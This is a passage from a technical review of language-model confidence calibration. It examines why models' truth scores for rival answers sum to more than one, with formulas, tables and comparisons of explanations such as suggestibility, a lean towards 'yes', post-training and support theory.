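Wang and Stengel-Eskin found the same pattern in two further tests, each with a main answer and ten distractors, so the maximum total was 11. One used GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, which suggests the pattern isn't limited to small models. The other used short biographies that a model wrote about real people. A separate program split each biography into single claims and checked them against Wikipedia, and the model wrote distractors for each claim.

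Totals are harder to interpret for biographies, because a claim and its distractor can both be true. One example in the prompt for writing distractors pairs the claim that Wright airplanes were involved in fatal crashes with the claim that they were praised for their safety. The contradiction weight should reduce the effect of such pairs, but only to the extent that the inference model identifies the claims as compatible.

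A more serious problem with all three comparisons is that the total depends on how many different answers the candidates contain. A model that reliably names the capital of France may produce several versions of "Paris", whereas one with no reliable answer to a question about a year may produce ten different years. The total could be higher for the year even if the model were equally suggestible on both questions. Questions with four fixed options would avoid this, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report only average totals over all questions. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also acknowledge that a right answer is only a proxy for knowledge, since a model can be uncertain about an answer it gets right.

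A large study of verification, *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), found no comparable effect of difficulty. In it, 15 models judged solutions to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect". The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. On harder problems, the models accepted a smaller share of the right solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend. If P(True) behaved the same way, totals would fall as questions became harder.

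The two results don't necessarily conflict. A judge can check a worked solution step by step, but it has to already know a birth year. And a problem that most models fail isn't always one that a particular judge knows little about. Still, the result counts against a general rule that models accept more wrong answers on harder questions.

#### Firm misconceptions

A firm misconception produces no excess, so the total can't flag it, and P(True) for the main answer may not flag it either.

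In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had models choose an option and then judge their own choice with P(True). Phalod used the AUROC to measure how well the scores separated right choices from wrong ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly selected right choice has a higher score than a randomly selected wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.886 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but only 0.667 on TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers reflect common misconceptions. Also on TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 0.494 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 0.363 for the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, which means TinyLlama's wrong choices tended to have higher scores than its right ones.

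One would expect these results if misconceptions score as highly as knowledge, but Phalod cautions that the two test sets don't cleanly separate one kind of error from another. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Asking a smaller Qwen model to audit the answer raised its AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620. Phalod scored only the chosen option, so there are no totals for these questions.

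### How saturation hides differences

A total is less informative when scores cluster near one. To measure this clustering, Wang and Stengel-Eskin took pairs of TriviaQA questions and compared the P(True) scores of Qwen3-8B's main answers to the two questions. The scores differed in 67% of pairs and were exactly tied in the rest. In nearly 40% of all pairs, they were within 0.001 of each other. If all the exact ties were at a single value, about 57% of the answers would share that value.

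This limits how well a user can screen out wrong answers. Accepting only answers with the highest available score would still let through about 24% of the wrong ones.

The crowding comes partly from the probability scale. P(True) depends on the log-odds of "True" against "False", $\ln(p_T/p_F)$, which have no upper limit. Log-odds of 0 give a score of 0.5, log-odds of 4.6 give 0.99, and log-odds of 9.2 give 0.9999. The two steps are equal in log-odds, but the first adds 0.49 to the total and the second adds only 0.01. Two distractors with scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 therefore look equally acceptable, although the odds of "True" are about 100 times higher for the second.

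Written scores are coarser still and can be even less informative. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* reports that chat-tuned models' written scores had no correlation with accuracy. Some reasoning models, particularly OpenAI's gpt-oss family, did somewhat better on hard questions.

Saturation can also produce a low ECE. If a model gives every top answer 0.9 and 90% of them are right, the ECE is zero, as it is for Tian and colleagues' system that always reports 50%. This can't happen with scores near one when the ECE covers all four options, because only a quarter of the options are correct. A model that gave every option 0.9 would then have an ECE of 0.65.

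Saturated scores still carry some information about which answers are right. For Qwen3-8B, Wang and Stengel-Eskin's TriviaQA scores distinguished right main answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.817. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues plotted the scores of every option from all six models together, right and wrong options generally overlapped, with no clear distinction. But pooling models that score answers differently can hide a separation that exists within each model.

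### Do more plausible wrong answers score higher?

Wrong answers clearly don't all get about the same score, as they would if models accepted any claim put to them. For the question about Carla's cello case, Qwen3-8B gave "a jar of pickles" 0.99, "a jar of honey" 0.12 and "a pair of binoculars" 0.01. All three came from the model's own list of probable answers, and it's hard to see why pickles would be more plausible than binoculars.

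In a similar biography example from Wang and Stengel-Eskin, Qwen3-8B gave a score of 0.49 to the claim that the actress Kalki Koechlin played Nandini in the film *Chandni Chowk to China*. It gave zero to distractors that moved the role to *Titanic* or *Dangal*. Among distractors with invented film titles, *Chandni Chowk to Russia* scored 0.45, *Chandni Chowk to Italy* 0.01 and *Chandni Chowk to Canada* 0.00.

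Formatting had a larger effect than any of these changes. A distractor that changed only the character's name scored 0.07. The same sentence with four asterisks in front and one on each side of the film's title scored 1.00. The total for this claim was 1.48 but would have been about 1.01 without the version with asterisks, so almost all of the excess came from stray punctuation.

A more systematic test compares how likely a model is to produce an answer with how strongly it endorses the answer when asked. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The two tasks were naming the category something belongs to, as in "a poodle is a kind of mammal", and replacing a word in a sentence with a synonym. Across candidate answers, they correlated the log-odds of generating the answer's first token with the log-odds of "Yes" when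 they asked the model whether the answer was correct. Log-odds avoid most of the saturation problem because they don't bunch up near a maximum.

| Task | All candidates | Wrong candidates only |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Synonyms | 0.58 | 0.37 |

Among wrong candidates, those the model was more likely to produce tended to get a stronger "Yes", but the relationship was modest. Based on the squared correlations, generation probability accounts for about 20% of the variation in the strength of the "Yes" in the category task and 13% in the synonym task. There are also exceptions. "Fruit" was the model's most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", but the model answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

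The correlations also pool candidates from many questions, so some of the association may reflect differences between questions rather than a preference among rival answers to the same question. For example, the model may be more likely to output "Yes" about familiar things.

Generation probability is an imperfect measure of plausibility, so the true link between plausibility and endorsement could be stronger than the correlations suggest. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out that a model should accept both "heart attack" and a rarer name for the same condition, but should produce the common name more often. Some wrong responses also have a high generation probability because they are short, generic and close to the wording of the prompt.

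Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem in their verification experiments by varying which model wrote the wrong answers. The same judges rejected wrong solutions from strong models much less often than those from weak models, but accepted right solutions from strong models only slightly more often. The likely explanation is that a strong model's mistakes look more like right answers. Strong models also tend to fail on harder problems, but difficulty had no clear effect on rejection, so it probably doesn't explain the result. The judges reasoned in writing before giving yes-or-no verdicts, so the size of the effect on P(True) is uncertain. If the effect carries over, wrong answers from a strong model will raise the total further above one than the same number from a weak model.

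## Why does a model accept several incompatible answers?

No single explanation fits all the measured totals. Training for chat raised them sharply in some models. A bias towards answering "yes" would also raise them, as would a tendency to treat a claim's presence in the prompt as evidence for it. Psychologists explain a similar pattern in people by support theory or random error. Under the usual assumptions of both accounts, however, the total for four options can't average more than 2, and average totals on MMLU reached 3.15.

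### Suggestibility

Wang and Stengel-Eskin build on earlier findings that language models rely more on their prompt when they are uncertain. In their example, a model with no information about the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan may give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate query, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Stating a claim in the query may make the model more likely to accept it.

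Wang and Stengel-Eskin express this as a formula. Let $\ell(c)$ be the model's latent confidence in claim $c$, meaning the confidence it would have if the prompt had no influence. Nobody can observe this directly. The score $s(c)$ is the latent confidence times a factor $\beta$, which is the same for all the rival answers to one question:

$$s(c) = \beta\,\ell(c)$$

The formula assumes that latent confidence is coherent, meaning that it sums to one over a complete set of rival answers. The scores then sum to $\beta$, and dividing each score by that total recovers the latent confidence. If ten birth years were equally plausible and each scored 0.6, $\beta$ would be 6 and the latent confidence in each year would be 0.1. $\beta$ should be close to one on familiar subjects and large on unfamiliar ones.

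The weak point is the assumption that $\beta$ is equal for all the options. Wang and Stengel-Eskin justify it by arguing that rival claims depend on the same small body of knowledge. But a model may know a lot about one option and almost nothing about another, and their own hypothesis implies that it should be more suggestible about the second. Suppose the latent confidence is 0.85 for Jupiter and 0.05 for each of the other planets. The invented scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5 would then imply a $\beta$ of about 1.06 for Jupiter, 14 for Saturn, and 10 for Uranus and Neptune. Dividing by the total of 2.6 would give Jupiter 0.35, far below its latent confidence of 0.85.

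$\beta$ can differ even between two spellings of one claim. Qwen3-8B gave a score of 0.49 to the claim that Kalki Koechlin played Nandini in *Chandni Chowk to China*, and 0.81 to the same sentence with the title misspelled as "Chandani". The stray asterisks had a larger effect, raising the score of another claim about her from 0.07 to 1.00.

The formula also works poorly for scores near one. No score can exceed one, so no latent confidence can exceed $1/\beta$. For the question about Carla's cello case, where the total was 5.91, the formula gives "a gun" and "a bomb" the same latent confidence, 0.17, because both scored 1.00. It cannot represent a model that is fairly sure of the gun but would also accept the bomb if asked about it.

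Wang and Stengel-Eskin's main evidence is that the truth scores had higher totals on questions the model got wrong. Part of that difference may come from the number of different candidate answers, and a constant bias towards "yes" would produce the same pattern, as the next part shows.

*Not One Belief* (2026) tracked a model's confidence in an answer, measured as P(True), over the course of a conversation. P(True) barely moved when the next turn repeated the question or agreed with the answer, and changed mainly when a turn proposed a rival answer. Suggestibility could explain this, since the rival is a new claim in the prompt while the original answer was already there. But contradiction is also an ordinary reason for doubt, so the result is only weak evidence of suggestibility.

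It is also unclear why a model would be suggestible. Wang and Stengel-Eskin compare suggestibility to sycophancy, since a chat model that tries to satisfy the user may accept a claim it can't refute. But deference to the user can't explain why answers in the user's turn scored lower on MMLU than the model's own.

Some researchers assume a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which knowledge plays no part. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) states that models tend to affirm any answer presented to them, and corrects the score of answer $a$ like this:

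$$\frac{e^{s(a)/\tau}}{\sum_{x} e^{s(x)/\tau}}$$

The sum covers the answer and its distractors, and $\tau$ is a constant chosen for each model. This correction cancels the error if every score is too high by the same amount, whereas dividing by the total cancels an error that multiplies every score by the same factor.

### A general lean towards "yes"

A model might also favor the reply "True" or "Yes" whatever the question. The natural way to describe such a lean is a constant added to the log-odds. If $p$ is the score without the lean and $a$ is the size of the lean, the observed score $s$ satisfies

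$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + a$$

With $a = 2$, the odds of "True" rise by a factor of about 7.4 for every option. The effect on the total depends on how sure the model was to begin with:

| Coherent scores | Scores with the lean | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.00, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07 | 1.20 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.95, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 2.30 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 | 2.84 |

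The same lean adds 0.20 to the total when the model is nearly certain and 1.84 when it is completely uncertain. With ten equally plausible birth years, the total would be 4.5. A fixed lean therefore predicts higher totals on questions the model gets wrong, as suggestibility does. It uses one number for all questions, whereas suggestibility needs a separate $\beta$ for each.

The two explanations imply different corrections. If a lean of about 2.04 produced the observed planet scores, the underlying coherent scores would be roughly 0.54, 0.23, 0.115 and 0.115. The $\beta$ model gives 0.35, 0.27, 0.19 and 0.19. Jupiter ranks first in both sets, but its score is above 0.5 only in the first.

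*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) applies a correction to P(True) that can remove such a lean. It fits a slope and a constant to the log-odds, using 500 TriviaQA answers already marked right or wrong, then applies both unchanged to a second set of questions. The constant offsets a lean in either direction, and the slope makes the scores more or less extreme.

Making coherent scores more extreme can't by itself push their total above one. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* attributes the clustering of P(True) near one to polarised token probabilities. But tripling the log-odds of coherent scores of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 gives 0.77, 0.02, 0.001 and 0.001, which total only 0.79. At most one coherent score can exceed 0.5, so making the scores more extreme pushes the others towards zero. For several rival answers to score near one, their scores must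 also shift upward.

#### Testing for a lean

One way to test a model for a lean towards "yes" or "no" is to ask it about a claim and its opposite. If it would otherwise score each at 0.5, a lean of 2 towards "yes", measured in log-odds, would raise both scores to 0.88, for a total of 1.76. In Li and colleagues' test, Qwen3.8-27B's scores for such pairs summed to 0.74 on average, which suggests a lean towards "no" instead.

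A second test separates a preference for a reply word from a tendency to judge claims true. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) combines each MMLU question with one of its options and has the model reply A or B, where A means true in some prompts and B means true in others. If swapping the letters changes the probability of "true" for the same statement, the model favors one letter. Assigning the letters at random prevents that preference from systematically raising scores, but a tendency to judge claims true would still raise them. The benchmark in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* read the probability of true from the label (A), so some of its high scores could reflect a preference for that label.

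#### Measurements in current models

Direct measurements show no common lean towards "yes". In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models questions such as whether "Savir is probably going to be at the party" implies that Savir might be there. They measured bias as accuracy on questions whose right answer is "yes" minus accuracy on those whose right answer is "no". The score ranges from −1 for a model that always answers "no" to 1 for one that always answers "yes".

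Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no". Scores ranged from −0.66 for a small Gemma 4 model to 0.84 for the smallest Qwen3 model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.10, Claude Opus 4.7 scored −0.25, and GPT-5.4-mini scored −0.34. Four of the models also appear in the MMLU experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues: Gemma 3 4B (0.19), Gemma 3 27B (0.03), Llama 3.1 8B (0.03) and Qwen3 4B (−0.57).

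The lean also changes with the wording. Opus 4.7 replied "yes" to 10% of questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid", but to 66% of matching questions that used "not correct" or "not valid", so it is risky to apply a lean measured with one prompt to another. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) measured the average preference for each reply, subtracted it, and checked whether the same correction worked elsewhere. The correction kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of transfers to a different prompt format and about 10% of transfers to a different model.

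Bhatt and Ivanova also found a moderate lean towards "no" in all 12 models they tested, on questions where half the right answers were "yes". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for the human tendency to agree with survey statements but instead found a tendency to answer "no" in English. Braun took questions about legal texts with two possible answers, such as "valid" and "void", and turned them into yes-or-no questions. "No" became 31% to 203% more common than the corresponding answer had been, depending on the model. The answer corresponding to "yes" came first in the original version, so a preference for the first choice may account for some of this increase. Four of the five models also said "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, where "no" means agreement. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

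Other tests have found a lean towards "yes". *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025), which calculated scores in the same way as P(True), found a lean towards "yes" on ordinary logic problems but towards "no" on statements about what must be the case. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes an "agreeableness bias" in models that grade other models' output. These models accept most right answers but also many wrong ones. A lean towards "yes" could explain this, but the wrong answers could also have been convincing.

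Written percentages are harder to explain this way because the reply contains neither "yes" nor "true", yet they gave higher totals than P(True) on MMLU. Models also don't seem to inflate numbers in general. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what number from 0 to 100 corresponds to words such as "likely". The numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" summed to about 96, and those for "probable" and "improbable" to about 91, whereas general inflation would have pushed these sums above 100. (The corresponding sums for people are 85 and 84.) A broader tendency to endorse whatever answer is under discussion could still raise written percentages, but none of these measurements isolates it.

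### Post-training

A base model has been trained to predict text but has not had post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of six models, having each judge the four MMLU options one at a time. They ran the post-trained versions with a plain prompt and with the chat format, where the answer was in the model's own turn. The table gives the ECE of P(True) over all four options. The average total can differ from one by at most four times the ECE, so the table also gives the range within which each base model's average total must lie.

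| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format | Average total of base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.280 | 0.233 | 0.24 to 1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.89 to 1.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 0.35 to 1.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.234 | 0.194 | 0.47 to 1.53 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.578 | 0.655 | 0.92 to 1.08 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.318 | 0.83 to 1.17 |

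The expected calibration error rose in every model, and its average over the six models went from 0.096 to 0.288. The base models' average total was at most 1.39, while the tuned models' average in the chat format was 1.98, an increase of at least 0.59. For the larger Llama model, the base version's average total was within about 0.11 of one, and the tuned version's total in the chat format was at least 1.35.

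Most of the increase in expected calibration error (ECE) came from the training, since the average was already 0.272 with a plain prompt. In three of the models, the chat format reduced ECE.

#### A lower limit from the Brier score

For the smaller Gemma model, the Brier score shows how large the change in the total was. Let $r$ be the average score of the right options, $w$ the average score of the wrong ones, and $B$ the Brier score. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so $B$ is at most the average absolute error:

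$$B \le \frac{3w + (1 - r)}{4}$$

This gives $3w - r \ge 4B - 1$. Assume that right options score at least as high as wrong ones on average, so that $r \ge w$. Then $2r$ is also at least $4B - 1$, and the average total satisfies

$$T = 3w + r = (3w - r) + 2r \ge 8B - 2$$

The tuned Gemma 3 4B had a Brier score of 0.565 with the plain prompt and 0.652 in the chat format. Its truth scores for competing answers therefore summed to at least 2.5 on average with the plain prompt and at least 3.2 in the chat format, compared with about one before tuning.

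#### Limits of the comparison

Some base models had P(True) totals near one because their scores hardly distinguished between the options. Gemma 3 4B's base version had a Brier score of 0.188, the same as giving every option 0.25. The base version of the 27-billion-parameter model did only slightly better, at 0.180, although it chose the right letter 73% of the time in an ordinary multiple-choice test. Before tuning, only the larger Llama model had both a near-coherent total and informative scores, with a Brier score of 0.099.

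Three of the base models had an ECE between 0.13 and 0.19, so their totals may already have been well above or below one. Written percentages give clearer evidence of an excess before post-training. The base version of Gemma 3 27B had a Brier score of 0.447 with percentages, which puts its average total at 1.57 or more under the same assumption. Post-training increases the excess but can't be its only cause.

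A stronger lean towards the word "yes" is unlikely to explain the increase. Bhatt and Ivanova found that tuned models usually had a weaker preference between replies than their base versions. On one set of reading questions, the base Llama 3.1 8B gave its preferred reply about 91% of the time and the tuned version about 63%, when 50% would have been correct. A model can also lean towards "no" and still give competing answers scores that total more than one. Qwen3 4B leaned strongly towards "no" in Hasan and colleagues' test, but the Brier score of its written percentages on MMLU (0.603) implies an average total of at least 2.8.

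Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two proposals for how post-training causes overconfidence. The first is that reward models, which score a chat model's responses during training, may give higher scores to confident responses even when they are wrong. The second is that training on human preferences concentrates probability on the preferred response and leaves too little for alternatives that may be right. This second proposal explains overconfidence in a single answer better than it explains high scores for several competing answers, because taking probability away from the alternatives should lower their scores.

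### Support theory

Support theory is Tversky and Koehler's explanation of subadditive judgments in people. In their account, people judge a hypothesis by comparing the support for it with the support for its rivals, where support is a measure of how strong the evidence seems. Write $S(A)$ for the support for hypothesis $A$ and $S(\text{not } A)$ for the support for its rivals taken together. The judged probability is

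$$P(A) = \frac{S(A)}{S(A) + S(\text{not } A)}$$

People's probabilities for competing hypotheses can sum to more than one because people give a hypothesis's rivals less support as a group than the rivals would get separately. Suppose four hypotheses each have support 1. Judged separately, the three rivals of any one hypothesis would have a total support of 3, and that hypothesis would get a probability of 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. If the rivals get only 1.5 as a group, the hypothesis gets 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4. The same is true of all four hypotheses, so their probabilities sum to 1.6.

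With only two hypotheses, there is no group to undervalue, so the two judgments sum to one. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, report that in experiments people's sums for two such events are normally distributed around one, and that with more events the excess over one grows with their number. They object that drawing attention to the parts of a group doesn't explain the result for two events, so Tversky and Koehler had to add it as a separate rule.

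If models worked this way, listing the rivals should bring the total closer to one, because it draws attention to each of them. The MMLU prompts listed all four options, and the totals still ranged from 1.35 to 3.15. This doesn't rule out the theory, since a model could still give listed rivals too little weight.

The size of the totals is a bigger problem. Assume that a group of rivals gets at least as much support as its strongest member. The two best-supported options then can't score more than one between them, and each other option can score at most one half, so for $n$ options

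$$T \le 1 + \frac{n-2}{2} = \frac{n}{2}$$

The limit for four options is 2. The P(True) averages of 1.35 and 1.98 are below it, but the averages for percentages, 2.43 and 3.15, exceed it, as does the tuned Gemma 3 4B's P(True) total of at least 3.2. To explain totals above 2, support theory would have to assume that a model gives an answer's rivals together less support than one of those rivals alone.

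### Random error

Costello and Watts propose that people follow the rules of probability but make random errors when they recall evidence. They imagine a memory that stores many past episodes, each with a mark showing whether event $A$ occurred. To estimate the probability of $A$, a person counts the marks, but misreads each one with probability $d$, which is less than one half. If the true proportion is $p$, the average estimate is

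$$p(1-d) + (1-p)d = p + d - 2dp$$

The first term counts the occurrences the person reads correctly, and the second counts the non-occurrences they mistake for occurrences. An event with $p = 0$ gets an average estimate of $d$, because every error raises the estimate, and an event with $p = 1$ gets $1 - d$, because every error lowers it. The errors cancel at $p = 0.5$.

For $n$ exclusive and exhaustive options, the true proportions sum to one. Adding up the average estimates gives

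$$T = 1 + nd - 2d = 1 + (n-2)d$$

The scores for two options sum to exactly one at any error rate $d$. With three or more options, the sum exceeds one by an amount that grows with the number of options. If $d$ is 0.1, one certain answer and three impossible ones would get 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, for a total of 1.2. Since $d$ is less than one half, the total for $n$ options stays below $n/2$, the same limit as in support theory.

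The average of 3.15 on four options therefore needs another cause. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's two examples with GPT-4.1 have totals of 6.19 and 9.56, which also exceed the limit of 5 for ten answers. Even totals below the limit can require implausible error rates. The P(True) average of 1.98 would need $d = 0.49$, which would put the average scores of right and wrong options between 0.49 and 0.51. This account also can't explain totals below one, like the 0.71 that Li and colleagues found for three labels.

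P(True) comes directly from the model's token probabilities and should be nearly the same each time the researcher repeats a prompt, so the idea of misread marks doesn't apply literally. But irrelevant features of the wording can act like random errors. The asterisks in the Koechlin example had a large effect, and the claim's original score of 0.07 could rise much further than it could fall.

#### Tests on people and models

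Costello and Watts test their account with combinations of judgments in which the errors should cancel. For any two events, probability theory requires

$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

Random errors add $d$ to two of the terms and subtract it from the other two, so the average should stay at zero even if all four judgments are wrong. In two experiments with people, the average was very close to zero. Other combinations leave one $d$ uncancelled, and these all showed about the same amount of bias, as the theory predicts.

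Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, applied the same method to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. They asked the models to write probabilities for 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics, with a separate query for each event and each combination of events. The models made errors similar to people's. When judgments were added and subtracted in ways that should equal zero, the deviation from zero depended on how many more judgments were added than subtracted. The larger model in each family deviated less.

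Zhu and Griffiths prefer a different explanation, called the Bayesian sampler. It assumes that a person imagines $N$ cases, counts those in which the event occurs, and moderates the result with a prior. The prior has the same effect as adding $b$ imaginary cases where the event occurs and $b$ where it doesn't. (Zhu and Griffiths call this number $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with Wang and Stengel-Eskin's factor.) The average estimate for an event with underlying probability $p$ is then

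$$\frac{Np + b}{N + 2b}$$

and the total for $n$ options is

$$T = 1 + (n-2)\frac{b}{N+2b}$$

This is the formula for random error with $d = b/(N+2b)$. With four options, four imagined cases and $b = 1$, the total is 1.33. With no imagined cases, every estimate is 0.5 and the total is $n/2$, so the Bayesian sampler can't explain an average of 3.15 either. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data fit both accounts, and that someone who always answered 0.5 would produce similar deviations.

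Their results are harder to reconcile with a single factor $\beta$. In probability theory, $P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$. Multiplying all three judgments by the same factor would leave the result at zero, but the models' results were above zero. Wang and Stengel-Eskin cite Zhu and Griffiths as consistent with their own findings, which is true in that both found incoherent judgments. But the pattern of errors fits better with something that pulls judgments towards the middle, at least for written forecasts by these older models.

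Newer models make fewer such errors when they write probabilities for future or hypothetical events. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a comparison by Imannezhad and colleagues in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments broke a rule of probability, compared with 58.5% of people's. In the stock forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar collected, the best model was also close to coherent. Hasan and colleagues note that the Imannezhad comparison used a single prompt format, whereas their own yes-or-no results changed with the wording of the question.

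Random error, the Bayesian sampler and support theory all predict that the probabilities of two opposite claims should sum to one. Qwen3.8-27B's written probabilities nearly did, but its P(True) scores summed to less than one. None of the three accounts predicts this shortfall, though a bias towards answering "no" would explain it.

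## What do the scores mean when all the options are in one prompt?

When one prompt lists all the options and yields a score for each, the researcher or the model makes the scores sum to one. Each score is therefore an option's share of a fixed total, and it depends on which other options are listed. Adding an irrelevant option can change it, and the scores still sum to one even if every option is wrong.

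### How joint scores come to sum to one

In the lettered format, the scores sum to one because the researcher divides each letter's probability by the total for all the letters. Suppose the letters for Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune have probabilities of 0.36, 0.18, 0.04 and 0.02, and other tokens share the remaining 0.40. The scores are then 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03. They would be the same if each letter's probability were a tenth as large, because the division keeps only the proportions. Sometimes a letter's probability isn't available. OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o returned only the five most probable tokens, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* counted any missing letter as zero.

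The same study told models that their written probabilities should sum to 1. A model can then work out the last number by subtracting the others from 1. For example, if the first three are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.95, the last is 0.01.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin conclude that a joint total of one is no evidence of coherent confidence, because a model can reach it "via simple arithmetic", which separate queries prevent. Their argument is decisive for scores based on answer letters, because the researcher divides those scores so that they sum to one. When the model writes out a list of scores, they don't show that it actually subtracts to reach one, but the possibility is enough to make the total uninformative.

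The joint scores may still be informative. A model asked only about Saturn may give it a high score because Saturn's day is under eleven hours long. If the prompt also lists Jupiter, the model can compare the two and correctly lower Saturn's score because Jupiter's day is shorter. The list also restricts the answer to four planets, which a query about Saturn alone doesn't do.

In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) derive what a model should do with this kind of information in a simple case. Suppose it has judged each option independently, giving option $k$ a probability $p_k$, and then learns that exactly one option is right. The probability that only option $k$ is right is $p_k$ times the product of $1 - p_j$ over all the other options. Dividing by the sum of these products gives

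$$\text{share}_k = \frac{p_k/(1-p_k)}{\sum_i p_i/(1-p_i)}$$

The planet scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5 correspond to odds of 9, 2.33, 1 and 1. Dividing each of these odds by their total gives shares of 0.675, 0.175, 0.075 and 0.075. Dividing the scores by their total instead would have given Jupiter 0.35. A constant lean towards "yes" multiplies all the odds by the same factor, so it doesn't change the shares.

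The formula's weak point is its assumption of independence. The question about the shortest day already implies that only one planet can be right, so a model that understands it should allow for that even when it sees a single option. If the scores are already coherent, the formula counts the one-answer constraint twice. It would turn scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 into 0.875 and three scores of 0.042.

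### Judging one answer with others in view

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tried a format in which the prompt listed five of the model's own sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas", and the model then judged whether one of them was true. In one example, the question was who the third US president was. The list had Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model had to judge Monroe.

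Showing the model the list, rather than only the proposed answer, clearly improved its judgments on short-answer tasks such as trivia, arithmetic and filling in a missing word. It helped less with long answers, such as computer programs and worked solutions to mathematics problems. Calibration was still fairly poor unless the prompt also included worked examples.

The improvement may have occurred because the list names rival answers or because its repetitions show which answers the model tends to produce. Jefferson appears twice, for example, which hints that he is the right answer. The experiment didn't separate these effects, and Kadavath and colleagues didn't add up the scores for rival candidates.

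Chat models' truth scores can fail to sum to one even when the prompt shows all the options, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found on MMLU. But those prompts listed each option only once, so they didn't show how often the model would produce it.

### Does an added option change the odds between the others?

A joint score has to fall when a new option takes part of the total, but the ratio between the scores of two existing options could stay the same. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the principle that this ratio should stay the same.

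Suppose a prompt lists only Jupiter and Saturn, and their scores are 0.75 and 0.25, so the odds are 3 to 1. The researcher then adds Mercury, whose day is very long, and it gets 0.04. If the principle holds, Jupiter gets 0.72 and Saturn 0.24, and the odds are still 3 to 1. If they get 0.66 and 0.30 instead, the odds have dropped to 2.2 to 1. Adding an option that scored only 0.04 has then lowered the log-odds by 0.31, from 1.10 to 0.79.

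The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proved in 1959 what this principle requires when every option has some probability. Each option $a$ must have a strength $v(a)$ that doesn't depend on the list, and its probability in a list $S$ must be

$$P(a \mid S) = \frac{v(a)}{\sum_{b \in S} v(b)}$$

The proof uses one option as a reference and defines every other option's strength as its odds against the reference in a list of two. Since the odds are the same in every list, these strengths determine the shares in every longer list.

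Coherent beliefs about mutually exclusive answers usually satisfy the principle. A forecaster who learns only that the right answer is on a list divides each listed answer's probability by the list's total, which leaves the ratios between those answers unchanged. The ratios could reasonably change if the choice of options were a clue, or if two options overlapped.

#### One added option

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested this on Jev, the commercial system from Li and colleagues' three-label test. Jev is a decision model, built to return probabilities for a given list of options. It sorted customers' messages by intent and news articles by topic. In nearly 300,000 calls, the researchers compared the log-odds of the right label against the strongest wrong label, with and without other labels in the list.

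Jev's answers vary a little between identical calls, so the researchers repeated the calls and subtracted the variation. On the two sets of customer messages, one added label shifted the log-odds by a root-mean-square of 0.20 to 0.52, which counts shifts in both directions. The variation between identical calls was 0.15 to 0.17. A shift of 0.3 would turn a probability of 0.70 into about 0.63 or 0.76. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which got at most 0.1% of the probability, shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23.

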